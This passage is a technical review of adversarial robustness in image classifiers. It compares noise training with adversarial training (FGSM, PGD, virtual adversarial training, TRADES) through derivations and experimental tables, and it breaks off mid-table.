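The noise in these methods treats every direction alike. For zero-mean noise with covariance matrix Σ, the curvature penalty becomes

½ trace(ΣH),

the sum, over the principal directions of the noise, of half its variance times the curvature of the loss. On the two-variable loss, where a variance of 0.01 in each input adds 0.06, putting the same total variance into the more strongly curved input adds 0.1. Noise aimed at sensitive directions therefore costs the model more, without being any longer.

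The gain can be far larger with more inputs. In the earlier example of a well-calibrated model with 784 inputs, evenly spread noise added a penalty of 0.0000064, and an adversary with the same budget added 0.1. If all the noise lies along the gradient, its penalty is 784 times larger, or 0.005. A factor of 20 remains because the noise still points the wrong way along the gradient half the time, and avoiding that requires a search that uses the gradient's sign. Real noise does worse because it has one covariance matrix for all images, while the gradient differs from image to image.

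Roth and colleagues built such a shape into a penalty on the squared gradient and found that how much it helped depended on the attack. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 test image with 100 draws of noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified all 100 noisy versions correctly. Accuracy was 65.8% with the shaped penalty, 57.9% with training on samples of correlated noise, 48.7% with an unshaped gradient penalty, and 46.5% with ordinary training.

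Against PGD with a budget of 8 (on the scale of 0 to 255), the advantage disappeared. The shaped penalty reached 10.0% accuracy, the unshaped one 11.2% and PGD training 40.5%. Roth and colleagues had chosen the penalty strengths to preserve clean accuracy, which limited both penalties' accuracy under attack. At a budget of 4, with stronger penalties, both reached about 47%, so the shape still made no difference. Roth and colleagues explain that the attacks' perturbations are correlated only over very short distances in the image, so their covariance matrix isn't far from that of unshaped noise.

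Shape seems to matter more inside a network. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and recorded how attacks changed the activity of its second layer. They then added Gaussian noise with the covariance of those changes to that layer and retrained only the later layers, on unmodified images. The comparison is fair in one important respect, as they scaled every kind of noise to the same variance per unit. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, gave these accuracies at ε = 0.16:

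| Noise in the second layer | Accuracy under AutoPGD |
|---|---|
| Full covariance | 33% |
| Separate variance for each unit, no correlations | 8% |
| Equal variance, no correlations | 4% |
| None | 0% |

The order changed when the noise was added to the first layer. At ε = 0.10, uncorrelated noise with a separate variance for each unit gave 56%, compared with 49% for noise with the full covariance. Strong noise lowered clean accuracy.

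The covariance need not be measured from an attack. Preble and colleagues also measured it from the second layer's responses to images with plain Gaussian noise. This gave 33% accuracy against AutoPGD at ε = 0.18, compared with 25% for the covariance measured from AutoPGD itself, though it was slightly worse against weak attacks. The first layers amplify some directions of the input and suppress others, so even evenly spread noise reaches the second layer with a covariance that reflects what the network is sensitive to.

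Adversarial training still did better, with 74% accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for the best shaped noise. Part of that difference may come from which layers were trained, since adversarial training adjusted the whole network, while Preble and colleagues froze the early layers for the noise training.

### Random noise inside adversarial training

Random noise works better as a supplement to gradient-based search than as a replacement for it. Starting PGD from a random point only slightly improves attacks with many steps, but single-step adversarial training can fail completely without a random start.

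Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained with FGSM can keep the loss low at the one corner of the allowed set that FGSM checks and high elsewhere. Suppose the loss along the line from the image to that corner is 0.1 + 4s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the distance covered. The loss rises at first, so FGSM steps all the way to s = 1, where the loss is back to 0.1. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak of 1.1 halfway along.

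How well FGSM training works depends heavily on the budget. Networks that Roth and colleagues trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 kept 54.0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4, close to the 57.8% from PGD training. At a budget of 8, FGSM training gave only 13.2%, compared with 40.5% from PGD training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Robey and colleagues measured 19% for FGSM training and 94% for PGD training. Results also vary widely at the same budget. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, the FGSM-trained network kept 43.5% accuracy in Robey and colleagues' work and 0% in Mądry and colleagues'.

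Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, explained why the results were so inconsistent. An FGSM-trained network can become robust, stay robust for many passes through the data and then lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD within a single pass, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Two runs with the same settings can therefore end very differently, depending on when training stops. To prevent this, they started at a random point in the allowed set, took one gradient step of about 1.25ε and clipped the result to the budget. On CIFAR-10, this gave about 45% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8, comparable to PGD training, after six minutes of computation.

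*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) argues that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter, rather than by preventing the model from preparing for a single corner. It shows that networks trained with a random start still collapse at larger budgets. A plain FGSM perturbation has length ε√d. With a uniform random start, a step of 1.25ε and clipping, the typical length is 0.89ε√d, because some pixels don't reach the limit. The straight-line approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over this shorter distance.

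They traced the collapse to the loss becoming strongly curved within the allowed set, which a single convolutional filter can cause. Their remedy, GradAlign, also uses random noise, but only to pick a point near the image where the gradient is measured. It penalises the model when this gradient and the gradient at the image point in different directions. This prevented the collapse at larger budgets, but differentiating through the gradients takes extra computation.

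De Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, then found that more noise could also prevent the collapse at large budgets. Their noise-augmented FGSM adds uniform noise of up to twice the budget to each pixel and takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image, without clipping. It matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness while training about three times as fast. Its perturbations have a typical length of 1.53ε√d, well above plain FGSM's, so shorter perturbations can't be the whole reason that noise helps. The noise may also work by moving the point at which training takes the gradient, which makes the step less likely to miss a peak in the loss.

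## How does virtual adversarial training work, and what if its direction is random?

Most experiments that compare noise training with adversarial training change more than the direction of the perturbation. They often also change its length, the computing time and the tuning. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) allows a cleaner comparison because its search for an adversarial direction starts from a random one. Skipping the search leaves the direction random and the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

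### The model's own prediction as the label

Adversarial training needs the correct label of every image, because it looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss on that label. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version that looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's prediction. The current prediction serves as a "virtual" label, so the method also works on unlabelled images.

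VAT measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives the K classes probabilities p₁, …, p_K at x and q₁, …, q_K at the perturbed input, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive when they differ. For example, if a prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037.

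At each update, the program stores the model's prediction p(x) for a batch of images. For each image it searches for the perturbation r, no longer than ε, that moves the prediction furthest from the stored one. It then adds the divergence at x + r to the loss, multiplied by a weight α, and changes the parameters to bring the prediction at x + r closer to the stored one. The full problem is

min over θ of E[ J(θ, x, y) ] + α · E[ max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D(p(x)‖p(x + r)) ].

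J is averaged over the labelled images, and the penalty over all images. On an unlabelled image, the penalty measures only how much the prediction changes when the image is perturbed, so a stable wrong prediction adds nothing to the loss. The model therefore has to learn the correct answers from the labelled images.

The update ignores the fact that r depends on the parameters and treats the stored prediction as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies the first simplification at an exact maximum, but it doesn't justify the second, so the update is not exactly the gradient of the problem above. Miyato and colleagues ignored the derivative of r because it was so volatile that including it spoiled the regularisation, and they fixed the stored prediction because doing so improved generalisation further.

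### Finding a direction where there is no slope

FGSM steps along the gradient at the image, but VAT can't do this. The divergence is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The leading term is therefore the curvature:

D(p(x)‖p(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian of the divergence with respect to r. Among all perturbations of length ε, the one that makes this largest points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The penalty is then (ε²/2)λ₁.

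Computing the eigenvectors directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, which is about 29 billion for a single CIFAR-10 image. VAT uses power iteration instead. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so v gradually turns toward the direction with the strongest curvature.

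In the two-variable example, the Hessian H has 10 and 2 on its diagonal. The curvature along the starting direction v = (0.6, 0.8) is 4.9. Multiplying v by H gives (6, 1.6), which rescales to (0.97, 0.26), and the curvature along this new direction is 9.5. Multiplying by H and rescaling again raises the curvature to 9.98, almost the maximum of 10.

The program can find the direction of Hv without building H. The gradient of the divergence is zero at the image itself and approximately ξHv at a tiny distance ξ along v, so one backward pass at x + ξv gives the direction of Hv. This method, called finite differences, estimates a derivative from the change over a small step. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to one millionth. With one power iteration, VAT takes at most about three times as long as ordinary training.

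More iterations did not help in the experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four.

Power iteration finds a direction whose sign is random. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and the curvature term is the same for both, but the true divergence can differ. Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, and the perturbation shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction. The curvature approximation gives 0.045 either way, while the true divergence is 0.059 for a step towards the decision boundary and 0.035 for a step away from it. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore compute the divergence for both signs and keep the larger. They report that this improves VAT.

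### TRADES puts the same penalty to work as a defence

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at almost the same problem while trying to make models resist attacks. They start by splitting the robust error, the share of examples the model gets wrong under some perturbation within the budget, into two parts. The natural error is the share the model gets wrong without any perturbation, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but that lies within ε of the decision boundary.

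One of their examples shows how low natural error and low robust error can conflict. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no natural errors, but a perturbation can move any input across a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the positive label is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its answer, so its robust error stays at 50%.

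Their method, TRADES, minimises one term for accuracy and another for stability. In the multi-class form that *SORA* (2026) sets out, the problem is

min over θ of E[ J(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of D(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ].

TRADES poses the same problem as VAT, with δ in place of r and β in place of α, but the settings differ. TRADES usually uses an ℓ∞ budget and searches with ten PGD steps. Its recommended weight for CIFAR-10 is β = 6, whereas Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in their benchmark experiments. The search in TRADES also has to start slightly away from the image, because the gradient at the image is zero.

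The TRADES penalty doesn't depend on the label either. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) applies it to unlabelled images, as VAT does, but takes the target predictions from a separate model that has had only standard training.

TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. This is good evidence that penalising the worst change in the prediction can produce a strong defence, but we can't infer from it how much worse a random direction would work when the aim is to lower the error on clean inputs.

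### Skipping the search

With no power iterations, the perturbation r is the random starting vector scaled to length ε. Miyato and colleagues call this random perturbation training (RPT). RPT compares the prediction on the noisy image with the model's prediction on the clean image, rather than with the correct label as ordinary noise training does. VAT makes the same comparison as RPT, so at the same ε the two differ only in the direction of r.

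Their 2017 paper reports these clean errors:

| Task | No penalty | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | not given | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | not given | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not given | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not given | 18.56% | 14.87% |

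When training uses all the labels, a random direction provides much of the benefit. RPT achieved 57% of VAT's improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. VAT's remaining advantage was small, at 20 test images out of 10,000 on MNIST and 49 on CIFAR-10, but larger than the variation between runs.

VAT also had a lower error on MNIST than adversarial training with the correct labels, which had an error of 0.71% with an ℓ2 budget and 0.79% with an ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ∞ result is only slightly better than RPT's 0.84%. An adversarial direction therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain in clean accuracy over a random one, even on the same network and after tuning.

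The gap is much wider in tasks where only a few training images are labeled and the rest are available without labels. With 100 labels on MNIST, RPT made five times as many errors as VAT. Its results also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 1.30 percentage points over three runs, compared with 0.03 for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the difference was only 0.31 points, less than RPT's standard deviation of 0.54.

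### The largest eigenvalue and the average

For small perturbations, we can compare the penalties exactly. A random direction of length ε has an average squared component of ε²/d along each of the d axes, so at equal radius

VAT's penalty ≈ (ε²/2) · λ₁,

RPT's penalty ≈ (ε²/2d) · trace(H).

Miyato and colleagues also describe VAT as penalising the largest eigenvalue of H and RPT as penalising the sum of all its eigenvalues. They don't calculate how much the two penalties can differ, but the number of classes limits the difference. The derivation below uses the definition of the KL divergence and does not come from the VAT papers.

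Differentiating the divergence twice at r = 0 gives

H = Σₖ (1/pₖ) · ∇pₖ ∇pₖᵀ,

where ∇pₖ is the gradient of class k's probability with respect to the input. The second derivatives of the probabilities drop out because the probabilities add up to 1 everywhere. Each of the K terms has curvature in only one direction, along its own ∇pₖ. The K gradients also add up to zero, so at most K − 1 of them are independent, and H has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Mathematicians say that its rank is at most K − 1.

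None of these eigenvalues is negative, so their sum is at least λ₁ and at most (K − 1)λ₁. VAT's penalty is therefore between d/(K − 1) and d times as large as RPT's. For ten classes, this gives:

| Input | VAT's penalty, relative to RPT's at equal radius | Radius RPT needs to match VAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (d = 784) | 87 to 784 times | 9 to 28 times VAT's |
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 341 to 3,072 times | 18 to 55 times VAT's |

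A model with ten classes has only nine independent probabilities, so at most nine independent directions in the input can change its prediction to first order. MNIST inputs have 784 dimensions, so a step in any of the other 775 directions leaves the prediction almost unchanged. A random perturbation spreads its length evenly over all 784.

With two classes, H has a single nonzero eigenvalue. The sum is then equal to the largest eigenvalue, and VAT's penalty is exactly d times RPT's. To second order, the two methods penalise the same quantity and differ only in scale. For logistic regression with weights w, Miyato and colleagues calculated VAT's penalty as

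(ε²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖₂²,

and RPT's is this divided by d. It is also the penalty that ordinary noise training adds to the logistic loss when each input has variance ε²/d.

In linear regression, the relationship holds at any radius, not only for small perturbations. VAT gives a ridge penalty proportional to ε²‖w‖₂², and RPT gives the same penalty divided by d. Because VAT measures change from the model's own prediction, it lacks adversarial training's extra term that grows with the residual. For these simple models, a larger weight α makes RPT equivalent to VAT on average.

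### What could explain VAT's lead

If the penalties often differ mainly in scale, a tuned RPT should be able to match VAT. Miyato and colleagues tuned both methods and VAT still did better, so we need to know whether they tuned RPT over a wide enough range of settings.

In 2015, Miyato and colleagues searched radii from 5 to 15 for RPT on MNIST and from 1 to 3 for VAT, with a penalty weight of 1 for both. Their later paper gives 2 as VAT's best radius. RPT would need a radius between 19 and 56 to match VAT's penalty at that radius, which is above the 2015 range. The later paper lists a wider range for RPT, from 1 to 50, but its MNIST errors match the 2015 errors after rounding, so the two papers may describe the same runs.

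A wider search might not have helped. A random perturbation of length 19 typically changes an MNIST pixel by about two thirds of the range from black to white, and one of length 56 changes it by twice the range. The small-perturbation formula does not apply at these lengths. Penalising the model for changing its prediction on an image that has become noise is different from making its predictions smooth around the original image.

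The 2015 paper also includes a two-class experiment, in which the RPT and VAT penalties differ only in scale to second order. The data are points on two interlocking half-moons or two circles in 100 dimensions, with only 16 points for training. RPT produced a sensible decision boundary for the moons but not for the circles, while VAT did so for both and had a much lower average error over 50 repetitions. But RPT would have needed ten times VAT's radius to match its penalty. Miyato and colleagues searched radii up to 2.0 for VAT and only up to 4.0 for RPT, so RPT could match VAT's penalty only when VAT's radius was at most 0.4. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether VAT would keep its lead at equal penalty strength.

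Scale is a less likely explanation for the widest gap, on MNIST with 100 labels. For that task, the 2015 paper searched VAT radii of only 0.2 to 0.4. To match a VAT radius of 0.4, RPT would need a radius somewhere between 3.7 and 11, and the 2017 paper searched up to 10. If that range also applied to RPT, and if VAT's best radius was still small, the search covered nearly all the radii RPT might have needed. This is uncertain because the 2017 experiment changed other settings, including adding noise to the hidden layers.

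### The variance test

RPT's penalty is also noisier. With two classes, the penalty depends only on the square of the perturbation's component along one direction. For a random perturbation, the standard deviation of that square is about 1.4 times its average, so one draw may apply almost no penalty and the next several times the average. VAT uses the same direction every time, apart from the sign. RPT could therefore train badly because its updates are erratic, even if its average penalty is right.

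Miyato and colleagues found that, on MNIST, the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient relative to the size of its mean was up to three times as large for RPT as for VAT. Averaging nine random directions at each update reduces the variation from the random draws by a factor of three, so they trained RPT this way. They used VAT's radius of 2 and a tuned penalty weight of 7, compared with 1 for VAT.

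RPT still performed worse than VAT, even though its gradient was no noisier at the start of training. This is good evidence that noisy gradients do not fully explain the difference in this setting, and Miyato and colleagues conclude that taking the maximum instead of the average matters in itself.

Their experiment doesn't settle the question of scale. The radius of 2 was best for VAT, but it is below the entire range that the 2015 paper searched for RPT. For small perturbations, multiplying the weight by 7 has the same effect as multiplying the radius by √7, so RPT with a weight of 7 and a radius of 2 is equivalent to RPT with a weight of 1 and a radius of about 5.3. By the rank argument, VAT's penalty was still 12 to 112 times as large as RPT's.

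If scale explained the whole gap between RPT and VAT, RPT's best weight should have been at least 87, rather than 7. Miyato and colleagues don't say how large a weight they tried. If weights in the hundreds did worse, RPT and VAT must differ in some way that the second-order formula leaves out. If the search stopped soon after 7, scale could still explain much of the gap. Tuning RPT's radius and weight together, while averaging over many directions, would help to separate these explanations.

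Miyato and colleagues' own explanation is that VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue and RPT the sum of the eigenvalues. This is also hard to reconcile with their argument that one power iteration is enough because the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the second. If one eigenvalue dominates, the sum is close to it, and the two penalties again differ mainly in scale.

The low rank of H may also explain why one iteration is enough. Multiplying by H once removes all the directions with zero curvature, which on MNIST are at least 775 of the 784. If the nonzero eigenvalues are similar, any remaining direction is nearly as good as the best one. One iteration therefore works well both when one eigenvalue dominates and when the nonzero eigenvalues are nearly equal, so its success is weak evidence about which is the case.

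### Decision boundaries close to unlabelled images

The second-order formula depends only on the slopes of the prediction at the image itself. A network's prediction can be confident and have almost no slope at every training image while a decision boundary lies close by. A VAT perturbation of length 2 can reach a boundary at a distance of 2 if it points the right way. A random perturbation of the same length typically advances only 0.07 towards a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, and one long enough to reach the boundary would destroy the image. This plausibly explains why a larger radius can't turn RPT into VAT in a deep network, even though it can in a linear model.

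Kim and colleagues think such boundaries are the main reason VAT works well with few labels. People who train models on unlabelled data usually assume that each class forms a dense cluster, with few examples between clusters. If so, the best decision boundary runs through the gaps. VAT penalises any boundary that passes too close to an unlabelled image, which pushes the boundary out of the clusters.

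They support this with a theorem about classifiers that fit the labelled data as well as possible while keeping their predictions stable under every small perturbation of typical inputs. Under the cluster assumption, such a classifier agrees with the best possible one on nearly all inputs, and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of labelled examples. VAT approximates this stability condition by checking only the perturbation that changes the prediction most. A few random perturbations are a much weaker check, since they can all leave the prediction unchanged even when a harmful one exists.

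This explanation fits the wide gap on MNIST with 100 labels, where the unlabelled images have to determine most of the boundary. But the theorem covers an idealised version of VAT that has an exact test for changes of label, and Kim and colleagues don't compare it with random directions.

VAT's perturbations on real images are also often large. Miyato and colleagues described the perturbed CIFAR-10 images as "on the verge of total corruption" at the radius with the best validation result. An account that assumes small perturbations can explain why VAT finds its direction so quickly, but it can't fully explain what training at that radius does.

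### The independent re-test

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, suspected that earlier comparisons of methods for unlabelled data were unfair, because each used its own network and its own amount of tuning. They reimplemented the main methods on one network, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, and gave each of them, as well as a baseline trained only on the labelled images, 1,000 trials of automatic tuning. These are the resulting clean errors:

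| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy term | 13.13% | 5.35% |

The Π-Model is the method most similar to RPT. It passes each image through the network twice, with different random changes, and penalises the difference between the predictions. The changes include shifts of the image and, on CIFAR-10, flips and added noise, so they are more varied than RPT's. The Π-Model also measures the difference by squared error instead of KL divergence. VAT beat it by 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN, which supports the advantage of an adversarial direction but doesn't isolate it from the effects of these other differences.

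Mean Teacher also relies on random changes, but it compares the prediction with that of a second network, whose parameters are a running average of the first network's past parameters. This gives a steadier target. It tied with VAT on SVHN, so on some tasks a random method can make up the difference by improving something other than the direction. (The entropy term in the last row rewards confident predictions on all images, and Miyato and colleagues had found that it helped VAT on the same two datasets.)

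Oliver and colleagues also found that unlabelled data helped less than earlier papers had suggested, largely because a well-tuned baseline did better. A different network with strong regularisation reached 13.4% error on CIFAR-10 using only the 4,000 labelled images. A network first trained to classify ImageNet photographs reached 12.09% after further training on the labelled CIFAR-10 images, lower than any method in the table. When Oliver and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, this network's error was 12.91%.

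All the methods did worse when the unlabelled images came from different classes than the labelled ones. With some mismatches, they did worse than training on the labelled images alone, although Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for this experiment.

VAT's radius is also hard to tune in practice. The best value was 6 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on SVHN, and someone with only 1,000 labels can't spare many to choose it. Oliver and colleagues estimate that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples.

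### Random augmentation overtakes VAT

VAT can perturb an input in any direction, including many that produce nothing like a natural image. Data augmentation uses changes that people already know keep the class recognisable, such as shifting or rotating a photograph. These changes can move an image much further than ε.

Augmentation was already competitive with VAT in 2017. Miyato and colleagues report that a method by Sajjadi and colleagues, which used random rotations, stretching and shearing, had an error of 11.29% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. VAT with only shifts and flips had an error of 11.36%, or 10.55% with the entropy term added.

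*Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Suzuki and Sato, 2020) combines the two ideas. Suzuki and Sato object that VAT's ball has the same shape around every image. A small ball doesn't connect images of the same class that lie far apart, and a large one may reach into another class. They therefore let VAT's search choose both the added noise and the settings of an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, scale and shear the image. The divergence again has zero gradient at the unchanged image, so one power iteration works as before.

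They also trained a version with random settings, which makes this a second test of direction:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 13.68% | 5.32% |
| Random transformations | 12.71% | 6.06% |
| Adversarial transformations | 11.70% | 3.10% |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations beat VAT. Choosing a suitable kind of change and searching for the worst one each lowered the error by roughly one percentage point. An affine transformation has only six parameters, few enough for random values to come fairly close to the worst case. But on SVHN, searching for the worst transformation halved the error. Suzuki and Sato gave the random version the settings they had chosen for the adversarial one, so the random version might have done better with its own tuning.

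The transformation has to preserve the image's class. When Suzuki and Sato allowed each pixel to move separately, the CIFAR-10 error rose to 14.27%, worse than VAT's. They suspect this broke up the structure of the objects. Adversarial training makes this problem worse because it tends to select the transformations that damage the image most.

By then, MixMatch, a 2019 method, had overtaken both on CIFAR-10. Like VAT, it penalises inconsistent predictions, but it uses random changes instead of searching for a worst case, and it blends randomly chosen pairs of images and their labels. Suzuki and Sato acknowledge that MixMatch did better than their adversarial transformations on CIFAR-10, while the two were roughly level on SVHN. They point out that MixMatch's results benefited from averaging the network's parameters over time, which they did not do, and suggest combining the blending with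 adversarial transformations.

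## Does training on noise make a network resist attacks?

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014, as a control for adversarial training. If any disturbance of the inputs would do, noise of the same size should protect a network about as well as FGSM images do. They trained maxout networks on MNIST with two kinds of noise. One moved each pixel up or down by ε at random, and the other added uniform noise between −ε and ε. Then they attacked the networks with FGSM, using ε = 0.25:

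| Training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise, −0.25 to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Adversarial training lowered the error by 71.5 percentage points. Training on ±0.25 noise lowered it by 3.2 points, and training on uniform noise raised it by 1 point. Goodfellow and colleagues give one figure for each kind of noise, so the small differences between the first three rows may be due to chance variation between training runs.

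A result like this is expected because FGSM can move a linear score on MNIST up to 28 times as far as random signs typically do. A network can learn to ignore ±0.25 noise almost completely while the attack can still easily push images across its decision boundary.

An appendix to the same paper describes a different kind of noise training. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, with no digit in them, and counted an error whenever a network gave some digit a probability above one half. An ordinary maxout network made this error on 98.35% of them. Training on noise images removed all of these errors, and it neither harmed nor significantly improved accuracy on clean test images. But a single FGSM step from a noise image could still make the network classify it as a digit.

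### Clean error in the same experiments

The first maxout network had 240 units per layer and already used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. Adversarial training lowered its error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images.

To reach the better-known figure of 0.782%, Goodfellow and colleagues also enlarged each layer to 1,600 units and changed the rule for stopping training. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. The original rule stopped training after 100 passes through the data with no improvement in the error on held-out images. Under adversarial training this error was nearly flat, so they used the error on FGSM versions of the held-out images instead. They then retrained on all 60,000 training images. Four of five runs had an error of 0.77% and the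 fifth had 0.83%.

The improvement from 1.14% to 0.782% amounts to 36 test images. Compared with the smaller network, which was the best one without adversarial training, the improvement is 16 images, and the new stopping rule may account for some of those. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that 0.782% is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that an earlier method achieved without adversarial training.

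"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports the error of the networks trained on noise only under attack, not on clean inputs. According to its summary, control experiments with noise and weight decay "failed to reproduce" the regularising effect of adversarial training, but it gives no clean error for noise to support this. The 2014 experiment is therefore good evidence that noise is a poor defence against FGSM, but weak evidence that it is a poor regulariser. The comparison of virtual adversarial training with random perturbation training is much better evidence about clean error.

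The experiment has other limits. It used one small dataset of nearly black-and-white images and gave the noise the same budget as the attack. It also used one-step FGSM as the attack in both training and testing.

### What a weak attack can hide

A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. Somewhere else in the allowed set there may be a perturbation that works, so error under attack is a lower limit on the true worst-case error. The limit can be very loose for networks trained on one-step examples, because a single step can jump over a peak in the loss that PGD finds. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which failed on every PGD image, is the extreme case. (Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden form of this failure.)

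FGSM training's advantage over noise training also appears smaller under a stronger attack. In the 2014 experiment, FGSM training led by about 68 points when tested with FGSM. In the MNIST experiments by Robey and colleagues, it led by only 14 points when tested with PGD. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and budgets, but much of the 2014 advantage seems to have been specific to the one-step attack. Adversarial training again has a large advantage over noise when the training attack is strong too.

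In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained network with FGSM images computed on the ordinary network. These caused an error of 19.6%, more than the 17.9% from images computed on the adversarially trained network itself. An attacker who knows a network's own gradient should do at least as much damage as one who uses another network's gradient. When the other network's gradient does more damage, the attacked network's own gradient is probably a poor guide to its worst inputs.

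The choice of attack matters just as much for networks with noise in them. Preble and colleagues tested their Fashion-MNIST networks with several attacks at ε = 0.16. These are the accuracies for three versions of the network, two of which had noise in the second layer:

| Attack | No noise | Equal, uncorrelated noise | Noise with full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 6% | 59% | 75% |
| One gradient step | 16% | 35% | 50% |
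| PGD | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 33% |

The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the harmful ones, without using gradients. Plain noise in the second layer protects fairly well against Square but gives almost no protection against AutoPGD at this budget, so testing with Square alone would overstate the defence.

Testing a network only with attacks computed on another network can be just as misleading, because a vulnerable network might seem safe. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested networks with perturbations computed on a separate network. On Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the share of successful attacks could fall from 80% or more to 10% or less.

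A sound evaluation uses attacks with many gradient steps and several random starting points, adds at least one attack that needs no gradients, and counts an image as safe only if every attack fails. The attacker should also know how the defence works. If the network adds noise to its inputs at test time, the gradient from one noisy copy points partly in a random direction, so the attacker needs to average gradients over many copies. Stutz and colleagues removed the dropout layers from one of their networks because randomness might influence the measured robustness. They also note that researchers have broken many published defences, often with attacks designed for each one.

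The attack budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Stutz and colleagues argue that it is too large in the example Tsipras and colleagues use to show that accuracy and robustness conflict. After the attack, the weak features together point so clearly to the other class that even someone who knew the data distribution perfectly would choose it. On this view, the classifier is right to change its answer, and the example doesn't show that robust classifiers must be less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues define robustness by the original label, whatever the perturbed input looks like, and their result holds under that definition.

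### Head-to-head tests with stronger attacks

Stutz and colleagues compared adversarial training with a baseline trained on random perturbations. They used EMNIST and an artificial dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. For adversarial training, they left half of the images clean and perturbed the rest with the attack. For the random baseline, they drew perturbations uniformly at random instead of searching for adversarial ones. The test attack took up to 40 gradient steps from each of five random starts, with ε = 0.3.

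The paper concludes from its graphs that training on random perturbations is "not effective". It also tests a weaker form of adversarial training, in which the search stops as soon as the network changes its answer. This gave better accuracy on clean inputs than the full search but less resistance to attack. Resistance therefore depended on how thoroughly training searched for harmful perturbations, and training on random perturbations involves no search.

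In these experiments, higher clean accuracy came with clearly greater resistance to attacks only under adversarial training. As the number of training images grew, ordinary networks made fewer mistakes on the test set, but attacks succeeded about as often as before.

Since noise can use a larger budget than an attack, the natural objection is that the noise in such comparisons is too small. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* provides a test with much larger noise. Its researchers trained small convolutional networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with uniform noise of at most 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 on each number. The noise was active only during training. They then moved each correctly classified image along the gradient, up to a Euclidean length of 5, and recorded the shortest step that changed the answer. Averaged over nine pairs of classes, the results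 on test images are:

| Largest noise in training | Clean accuracy | Correct images that the attack changes | Average length of a successful attack |
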